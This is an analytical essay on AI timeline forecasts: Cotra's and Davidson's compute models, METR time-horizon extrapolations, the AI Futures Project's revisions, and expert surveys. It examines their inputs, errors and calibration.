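Tom Davidson, who had earlier forecast AGI from elapsed time and research effort, extended Cotra's model in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). In Cotra's model, AI doesn't affect the growth of effective compute until it becomes transformative. In Davidson's, AI gradually takes over cognitive tasks, which are weighted by their economic value. His best guess was that AI able to do all of these tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them.

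Two feedback loops operate while developers cross that gap. In the first, which Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* calls a "wakeup", investors see what AI could earn and pay for much larger training runs. In the second, AI does some of the research on algorithms and chips, which produces better AI that does more of the research. According to Alexander, these changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

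When Alexander wrote his retrospective in February 2026, he thought the second loop had barely begun to have an effect. By November the AI Futures Project was attributing a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic to AI itself. But the loop can't explain why Cotra's date already looked too late at the start of the year.

### What the report card changed

Alexander's explanation relies on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices, but they left out the length of training runs, which Epoch AI says has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Their largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to grow 1.3-fold a year but which grew about threefold.

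If transformative AI needs 10^35 FLOP, which is close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, it needs twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computation than GPT-3.

```
years needed = 12 / log10(growth per year)
```

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date, from 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's rates after 2025 | 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| Alexander's figure for Cotra and Davidson | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
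| Cotra's rates, with measured progress in algorithms | 5.6 | 16 | 2036 |
| All measured rates | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

A figure of 2.5 fits Cotra's median better than 3.6 does, and Crox also gives 2.5 for Davidson's original settings. Alexander's figure may include the rapid scale-up that Cotra expected before 2025. With either figure, Cotra would have got a date in the 2030s if she had known how fast algorithms would improve.

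Alexander says that the corrected model gives 2030, and presents this as the result of fixing the growth rates. Crox's own account is different. He made two changes, and each had a large effect alone:

| Effective compute needed for full automation | Original growth | Measured growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^36 FLOP (Davidson) | 2040 | late 2034 |
| 2 × 10^32 FLOP (Crox) | 2032 | late 2028 |

(Crox gives 2040, not 2043, as the original model's date.) Allowing for a slowdown in spending and research, he got a mean of 2030 and scenarios from 2026 to 2035.

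So the measured change alone brings the date only to late 2034. Crox got an earlier date by also cutting the compute requirement by a factor of 5,000. He based this cut on his estimate that AI systems in late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the work of AI research, and on Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data and that this change is the more debatable of the two. Crox chose this decisive input, one of two, by judgement when many people already expected AGI around 2030, so the corrected model's agreement with current forecasts supports them less than it seems to.

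### A wide forecast that was still overconfident

Some of Cotra's inputs were wrong, but nobody can yet say that her median was, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. Her model gave an 8% chance that it would arrive by 2030. Compared with a forecaster who gave 50%, the model will have assigned about a sixth as much probability to the actual outcome if it arrives by then, and nearly twice as much if it doesn't.

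Still, the model gave a probability under 10% to dates that many informed people now consider likely, despite its wide range of uncertainty. Epoch AI reports that the computing requirements ran from 10^24 FLOP at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10^52 at the high end of the evolution anchor. Nearly all of the model's uncertainty came from how much computation is enough. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in 2022 that Cotra had entered the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms as single values, which made the model overconfident.

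A simplified case shows why he was right. With the requirement fixed at twelve orders of magnitude, there is no chance of crossing the gap by 2032 if growth is certain to be 2.5 times a year. If growth is equally likely to be 2.5, 5 or 10 times a year, the crossing takes 30, 17 or 12 years, and the chance by 2032 is one in three. Using only the single value leaves out the early dates, however carefully the forecaster chose it.

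Cotra wrote that, of the main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress and had done "very little research" into it. When she posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the estimates were "very much in flux". These warnings did not widen the probability distribution, so someone who read only the 8% could not have known that the growth rate behind it was a rough guess.

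Some of Cotra's inputs held up very well. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalled that her model had predicted training runs costing $1 billion in 2025. In 2022, superforecasters had predicted that the largest run of 2024 would cost $35 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Measured against that run, Cotra's prediction was too high by a factor of 2.5, and the superforecasters' was too low by a factor of more than ten.

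### How the critics did

Yudkowsky had criticized the method in 2021. He thought the anchors had no connection to how anyone would build AI, and that a new approach would make the calculations irrelevant before the 2050s. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would find something better in the meantime.

Yudkowsky was right about the direction, at least by the standard of today's forecasts, but it is harder to say whether he was right about the reason. Alexander thinks no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described has happened, because the relationship between computation and capability has mostly held. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that one happened in 2024, when developers began to get better answers by letting models compute for longer after training. It quotes an estimate that GPT-5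 used only about 2.5 times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

That is a problem for a model built on training compute. Counting the new technique as algorithmic progress would rescue the model, but then "algorithmic progress" covers any improvement that training compute doesn't explain, and nobody could have extrapolated it from a study of image classifiers. Yudkowsky seems to have been partly right, since the framework couldn't predict this kind of change, although the change was too small to make the framework useless.

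Alexander defends the stranger anchors, such as the nematodes, by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving the median almost where the most plausible anchor would put it. The same reply compares this to an economist whose growth forecast includes the Second Coming at one end and generous aliens at the other. Even if the extremes cancelled out, a prime minister would have doubts about the middle of the forecast, because it came from the same economist.

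David Schneider-Joseph found a more specific fault, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra had estimated that machine learning in 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this on comparisons between other technologies and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph noted that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. Even at the slow rate of progress Cotra assumed, algorithms improve 256-fold in twenty years, nearly the whole gap she was estimating. Her figure therefore can't have been much evidence about the algorithms of 2020 in particular.

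The blogger Nostalgebraist had a different objection, that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips, would continue. That assumption turned out not to matter much. At Cotra's rates, cheaper computation supplies between three and four of the twelve orders of magnitude. At the measured rates, the twelve orders take much less time to reach, so cheaper computation supplies only about one and a half. Nostalgebraist added in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper and deserved even less trust. That forecast turned out to be the least accurate input, which supports his broader point that a model with many parts can depend on one or two of them.

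### Whether the answer came first

A commenter under Astral Codex Ten's retrospective suggested that "social pressures and vibes" may have determined Cotra's date before she calculated it. On this view, if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the answer looked reasonable again. The commenter considered this the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not deceit. Yudkowsky made a broader charge in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, writing that Open Philanthropy had arrived at its timelines invalidly and had let them control its funding.

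The most important input gives this suspicion little support. Alexander found that Cotra had only one usable study, by Hernandez and Brown, which showed that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. Cotra slowed this to two or three years because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test, whereas nobody could yet do so for transformative AI. If she had used the study's rate unchanged, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 24 years instead of 30, for a date of about 2044. Her caution therefore accounts for about six years of the error. The rest came from the study, which measured an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the savings in computation.

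The anchors gave a modeller more freedom. At Cotra's growth rates, the short-horizon anchor alone gives about 2043 and the long-horizon anchor about 2055, so changing the weights on the anchors could move the answer by a decade. The commenter also noted that in 2022 Cotra brought her personal median forward to 2040 after about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. She attributed the changes mostly to further thought and conversation, and they moved her in the same direction as opinion around her.

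However, she made them before the release of ChatGPT, which changed opinion far more. An engineer who worked on Davidson's model recalled that its basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, so Open Philanthropy was developing a case for shorter timelines well before they became fashionable. A date chosen to please the wider world would probably have been later than 2050, given what superforecasters thought, so the pressure critics have in mind would have had to come from a much smaller circle. None of this rules out unconscious tuning, but an unbiased forecaster could have made the same mistake about algorithms.

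### Where the uncertainty is now

Researchers still disagree about how fast algorithms improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about three or four times a year but questions what they measure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 16 to 60 times a year by tracking how little training compute later models needed to match earlier ones. A LessWrong commenter on the post objected that the result depends on a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, that would make almost any successor look efficient. If the objection is right, the usual figure of about three still holds. But the range of published estimates is now wider than the error that undermined Cotra's forecast.

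The measured growth may also not last. Seven years of growth at 10.7 times a year would cover a little over seven of the twelve orders of magnitude, leaving just under five at the start of 2027. Developers would cover the rest by late 2031 at the same rate, by about 2035 if growth fell to 3.6 times a year, and by about 2039 at Cotra's rate of 2.5 times a year.

Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when the largest will last about nine months, because longer runs make little economic sense. Losing this source of growth, a factor of 1.4, would delay the crossing by less than a year. Money is a more serious limit. Crox calculated that companies could keep up the present growth in computing power only until about 2030, after which each would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for its next generation of models.

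All of these dates depend on 10^35 FLOP being the right target, and comparing machines with brains can't confirm that it is. Crox revised the target based on what existing systems could do. The AI Futures Model, a successor to Cotra's and Davidson's models, also relies on measured performance instead of biology.

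## Extrapolating measured AI performance

Forecasters who start from what AI can already do mostly rely on the nonprofit METR, which measures AI systems' time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A forecaster can estimate the time horizon an AI would need to replace a programmer, then extrapolate the trend to work out when AI will reach it.

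### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. To get these times, METR hired programmers and other specialists with about five years' experience, timed them, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

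```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

t = time the task takes a person
h = the AI's 50% time horizon
β = how steeply success falls as tasks get longer

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)
```

The AI has a 50% chance of success on a task of length *t* = *h*. The 80% horizon is always shorter than *h*, and in the first data it was shorter by a factor of four to six.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success varies among tasks of that length, so it isn't 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

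The horizon also applies only to the kind of work METR tested, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, according to METR (2026).

### From three hours to a work-year

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Its o3 model, released in April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days and that the 80% horizon had grown at almost the same rate. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set to 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, but the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

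In May 2026 METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An AI might have to manage tasks of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, before it can take over a company's programming, and some forecasters have required three work-years.

```
one work-year:       2,000 / 3.1 = 645      = 9.3 doublings
three work-years:    6,000 / 3.1 = 1,935    = 10.9 doublings
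```

| Time per doubling | One work-year | Three work-years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 2.3 years, August 2028 | 2.7 years, January 2029 |
| 4 months | 3.1 years, June 2029 | 3.6 years, December 2029 |
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | 5.4 years, October 2031 | 6.4 years, September 2032 |

The forecast date depends much more on the growth rate than on the target. With a doubling time of four months, tripling the target delays the date by about half a year, while lengthening the doubling time to seven months delays it by more than two years.

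For the same reason, even large errors in the level of the horizon have a limited effect. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't allow for how much tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate. METR also found that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in its code as the people who maintained it, and that AI performance matched the contractors' times. Measuring horizons by the times of people familiar with the work would therefore add 9 to 17 months.

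The growth rate is harder to settle. The fast trend was less than two and a half years old when METR added Mythos. Under Lindy's law, it has only a 43% chance of lasting the further 3.1 years that the four-month case requires. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. On this view, horizons grew quickly because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. Companies can't keep expanding it at that rate once it takes up a large share of their computing budgets.

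### Extrapolating past the end of the ruler

No task in METR's set takes a person more than 30 hours, so a forecast for 2,000-hour tasks is about tasks almost 70 times as long as the longest one in the set. The set is also weakest for its longest tasks. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates. When METR added Mythos to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and it has not extended the chart since.

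Near this limit, improving a model's results can lower its estimated time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a test on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. When the analyst counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the horizon fell to 9 hours, because the fitted curve was no longer flattened by a few careless failures on easy tasks. A change of that size moves the forecast by less than two months. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of error than the choice of curve.

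A deeper problem is that some doublings may be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs and found that tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, so roughly a third of the doublings between it and Opus 4.6 fell in the easy stretch below 30 minutes. That may explain part of the speed-up since 2024. Nobody knows whether going from 30 hours to 2,000 will be easy or hard.

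METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. A program has to be able to score them, and none involves dealing with other people or other AI systems. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* considers many of them extremely unrealistic. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, so messiness would lower AI's performance but not its rate of improvement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the forecasts with more recent data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found, however, that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extending METR's trend would predict. This finding covers only four months at one company, and Anthropic has not released comparable data. If the gap persists, the seven-month row of the table will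 be a better guide to real work than the four-month row.

### The S-curve that arrived too early

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani tried to show in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth in AI capabilities was already slowing. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 leading models. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at the inflection point, so this one would level off at a little over three hours.

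According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic released new models that continued the exponential trend on the day the paper appeared. On 20 February, METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart with a horizon of 12 hours, more than three times the implied ceiling. On only the tasks that METR keeps private, the model's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, still twice the ceiling. In December, before the paper came out, METR had published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. That estimate was already above the ceiling, although its uncertainty range reached down to 1 hour 49 minutes.

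The researchers' method made such a mistake likely because it minimised the squared error in minutes. A 10% miss was therefore an error of 17 minutes for the newest model in their data but only about half a minute for GPT-4, so a handful of recent models determined the shape of the whole curve. METR also points out that tiny differences in data from before the curve bends can produce very different ceilings.

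Ge and colleagues were more careful than their critics suggest. They wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are. They also proposed a second model, in which an AI's ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for its training in reasoning. In this model, growth looks exponential as long as a new technique takes over whenever an old one runs out. The model put the bend in the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026, about a month after METR last added to its chart, so the chart can't be used to test that date. The model is also a fair account of the assumption behind a five-year extrapolation, that researchers will keep finding new techniques before the old ones run out.

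### From coding to everything else

Extending METR's line assumes that the resources behind AI progress will keep growing steadily and that AI won't speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project dropped both assumptions in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which it published in December 2025. Its model has three main milestones before superintelligence:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** an AI that can do all of a leading AI company's coding without human programmers.
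- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** an AI that also matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, so that the company no longer needs human researchers.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The forecaster first chooses the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The model extends METR's trend to that horizon, using effective compute in place of calendar time, to estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires. It then projects how fast a company can get there, given its chips, its staff and the help it gets from AI. Once coding is automated, the pace depends on how quickly AI's research taste improves and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Repeating the calculation many times with different values for each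 input produces a probability distribution.

Much depends on whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. The AI Futures Project argues that they eventually must, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and an exponential never reaches infinity. Growth of this kind is called superexponential. A small change in the assumption has a large effect on the 9.3 doublings to a work-year:

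```
first doubling takes 4 months, and each later one takes
    the same time as the one before     37 months in all
    10% less                            25 months
    10% more                            57 months
```

If each doubling takes 10% less time, starting from a horizon ten times shorter adds only about four and a half months. A superexponential forecast can therefore depend very little on the performance METR measured and heavily on a growth assumption with hardly any data behind it. The METR author found that changing this assumption alone could move the model's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

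### AI 2027 and the "least bad" model

The same group became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario describing month by month how AI might take over coding and then AI research during 2027. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A supporting model forecast when a "superhuman coder", a more demanding version of the Automated Coder, would arrive. With median settings, it gave January 2027 if growth was superexponential and September 2028 if it was exponential. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected the model to have flaws he didn't know about.

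The blogger titotal objected that the supporting models had very little empirical validation. No data supported the superexponential curve, and the modellers could just as well have chosen a differently shaped one. Elsewhere, they set aside a curve fitted to test scores and used their own judgement instead. They also publicised a graph that didn't match what their model typically produced.

Lifland accepted several of these points, promised corrections and awarded titotal $500. But he defended the approach, replying that a forecaster still has to estimate some important factors for which there is no good data. He had put the chance of superexponential growth at 45%, and wrote that even someone who ruled it out should give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He called the model the "least bad" one available. Publishing it showed readers where the forecast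 came from and gave others something to improve.

He was right that leaving a factor out is also a guess about its value. But a model can be better than all its rivals and still be wrong by many years, so being "least bad" is a reason to consult it but doesn't justify a narrow range of dates. One reader of the exchange pointed out that seeing a simple trend that points to a date is very different from learning that some well-informed people have an intuition about that date and have found equations that fit it. Lifland mostly agreed, and conceded that he had probably fitted some of the settings to his existing beliefs without meaning to.

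titotal's criticism did have an effect. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Lifland set his median for AGI at 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model, and at 2035 that November.

### Four updates in a year

The new model of December 2025 put the arrival of the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model had. About one year of the delay came from revised estimates of the time-horizon trend. Two came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. The old model had assumed in effect that software research never gets harder, and it had a bug that exaggerated the early speed-up. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments use added another. The forecasters acknowledged that better modelling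 had changed their views more than new evidence had.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then adjusted the model's output by judgement. These are their medians for the Automated Coder:

| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | AI speeds up research less at first; resources grow more slowly |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Time horizons double faster than they had thought |
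| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New estimates from coding speed-ups and revenue |

According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in April. He also lowered the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a plain extrapolation from Mythos, the first change would bring the forecast forward by about 16 months and the second by another 6. The two changes may double-count some evidence, since Opus 4.6's measured horizon had already helped persuade him that the trend was faster.

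By August, the authors had come to think that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasting, above all because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. Their favourite alternative was uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Lifland and colleagues assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone:

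```
doublings needed = log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 4.2
time needed      = 4.2 × 5 months = 21 months, so May 2028
```

Estimates of the present uplift differ widely. An experiment by METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought those figures were too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With the other two numbers fixed, raising the present uplift from 1.04 to 4 moves the forecast about two and a half years earlier, from April 2030 to September 2027.

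In November, METR's report on Anthropic pointed to the 1.7-fold speed-up, which even Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors now all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Lifland and colleagues supported the new date with several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The extrapolations agree partly because they use the same sources, chiefly METR's report and Anthropic's own figures.

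The group also filtered its existing model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In half of those, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027. The dates were later when the group also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. Filtering is a correct use of Bayes' rule if the model is sound. But more than 96% of the simulations did not match the present, so the new date came from the few with unusual settings. The group looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusion.

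Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research has sped up but denies that this supports a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. People who expect a long wait mostly think that an AI good at AI research would still lack data from other fields, such as law or management. A faster pace at Anthropic is about equally likely whether or not they are right, so it should hardly change their minds. This is a good objection to the TED-AI forecast, but it doesn't apply to the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

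### Whether the revisions were predictable

Good forecasters change their minds when evidence arrives, so frequent revisions are not a fault in themselves. What a rational forecaster should avoid is a revision that can be predicted. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance of an Automated Coder by 2029 and expects next month's data to move this to either 60% or 20%. Today's probability has to equal the average of the later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

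```
even odds of 60% or 20%:          0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%
60% four times as likely:         0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%
```

Anyone who thinks the encouraging result is four times as likely should say 52% now. Otherwise they are leaving out something they already believe.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo seems to have put off an update he expected to make. He wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he would revisit the question within a few months and expected to move his dates earlier. In April he moved his median about a year and a half earlier. If he really expected an earlier date on average, he should have moved part of the way in December. Mowshowitz similarly complained that people should have reacted to the companies' statements months before METR's report.

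The rule allows one direction to be more likely than the other. A 40% forecast might have a 90% chance of rising to 42% and a 10% chance of falling to 22%, because the weighted average is still 40%. The rule applies to probabilities, not medians. If an event has a steady 10% chance of happening each year, the median wait is always about six and a half years, so each year without the event pushes the median date back by a year without any mistake by the forecaster. Critics of a forecast that always puts the event a few years away therefore need to show that its probabilities were too high.

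The direction of the group's revisions shows little bias. Lifland moved his dates later twice in 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. If five revisions were each equally likely to go either way, there would be a 31% chance that they changed direction at most once, as his did.

The size of revisions can be more revealing. If a rational forecaster starts at probability *p*, the squared changes in their forecast add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the question is settled. Starting from 50%, the average total is 0.25. Someone who goes from 50% to 20%, then to 60%, back to 20% and up to 60% again has already reached a total of 0.57, and is probably overreacting to news. The AI Futures Project publishes full probability curves, so anyone could apply this test to its forecasts for a fixed date, although a convincing result would need forecasts on many questions.

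The surprise in November is some evidence against the model, but a single miss can't show that the forecasters are badly calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see a result with a 4% chance about once in 25 tries. METR also would not have been surprised if progress at Anthropic had sped up only 1.3-fold, which would put AI's share at about 1.2-fold.

Still, the miss should reduce trust in the model. Suppose an observer was 80% sure that it was broadly right, and thought the result had a 30% chance if it was wrong. The observer's trust should then fall to about 35%:

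```
0.8 × 4% : 0.2 × 30% = 3.2 : 6 = 35% : 65%
```

The authors' largest correction in December 2025 lowered their estimate of how much early AI speeds up research. Eleven months later, they were surprised that AI was speeding up research more than the corrected model had predicted. They had therefore first overestimated and then underestimated the quantity on which their forecast for 2027 most depends.

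## What surveys and expert disagreement can support

The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on the judgement of a handful of colleagues. Surveys instead collect forecasts from hundreds or thousands of researchers, in the hope that individual mistakes will cancel out. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has run the largest series, with four rounds since 2016. The 2047 date for AI being able to do every task and the 2116 date for the full automation of labour both come from the 2023 round, although they seem to refer to the same event.

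### Tasks and occupations

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered the questions that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Chance decided which version of the question about human-level AI each of them saw. One group of 1,714 estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 people estimated when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both versions told respondents to think about what would be feasible and to ignore adoption. (Sarma and colleagues describe the occupations question as requiring economic deployment, but its wording rules that out.)

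AI Impacts held a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, its 1,580 usable responses brought both dates forward again. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reach 50%:

| Survey | Every task | Years away | Every occupation | Years away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
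| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it has been at least 56 years later every time. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that in 2023 the group asked about tasks gave a 50% chance that machines could do them all by 2047, while the group asked about occupations gave only about a 20% chance by 2051.

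Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. They point out that the occupations group first had to give dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to think of a job that would be among the last automated. That probably brought hard cases to mind. People who see only the phrase "every task" may forget that it includes the hardest ones, so the later date could be the better considered of the two.

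Whatever the cause, the respondents evidently didn't have a settled date in mind that they would have given in answer to either question. Surveying more people would not help, since a larger sample only measures more precisely how people respond to a particular wording. Another change of wording had a smaller but still large effect. People who named the year by which they gave "every task" a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a wait of 34 years.

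The changes between survey rounds are more informative than the forecast dates. From 2022 to 2023, the expected wait for human-level AI fell by 37% under the tasks wording and by 35% under the occupations wording. In the next round it fell by 25% and 20%, respectively. Since 2022 the occupations wording has consistently made the wait about four times as long, and a consistent wording effect can distort the dates without hiding the trend. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that researchers now expect human-level AI sooner than they did, but poor evidence that it will arrive in 2042 or 2098.

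Adamczewski combined the tasks and occupations versions of the 2023 question and got a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Combining them avoids picking whichever number one prefers, and he found that people report the tasks figure far more often. But there is no evidence that the right answer lies between the two. The combined figure also doesn't show how much respondents disagree. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For occupations, the answers for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so few respondents gave answers close to the median.

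Critics more often complain about the response rate, which was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a good case that this matters less. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have declined because of their views on it. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and expected human-level machines sooner, so a more representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. The 2024 sample probably also had too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

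### Forecasting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute takes a different approach with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters again and again. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as an AI system on the market that meets two conditions:

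- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms an employee at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists did not say when they thought such a system would exist. They gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that it exists, and then the year in which this would happen if it happened at all. The median expert gave 80% and 2050, and the median superforecaster 80% and 2047. Because the years are conditional, 2050 isn't the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not:

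```
chance by a given year = chance before 2100 × chance by that year if it happens

2039    80% × 25% = 20%
2050    80% × 50% = 40%
2065    80% × 75% = 60%
```

Even odds fall somewhere in the late 2050s. (Multiplying medians is only approximate, since the typical answers to the two questions may come from different people.)

The institute asks about the panel's future opinion because it can score such a forecast by counting votes, whereas nobody may ever be able to prove that AGI exists. In the first wave, in mid-2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute mistakenly reported this predicted vote share as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

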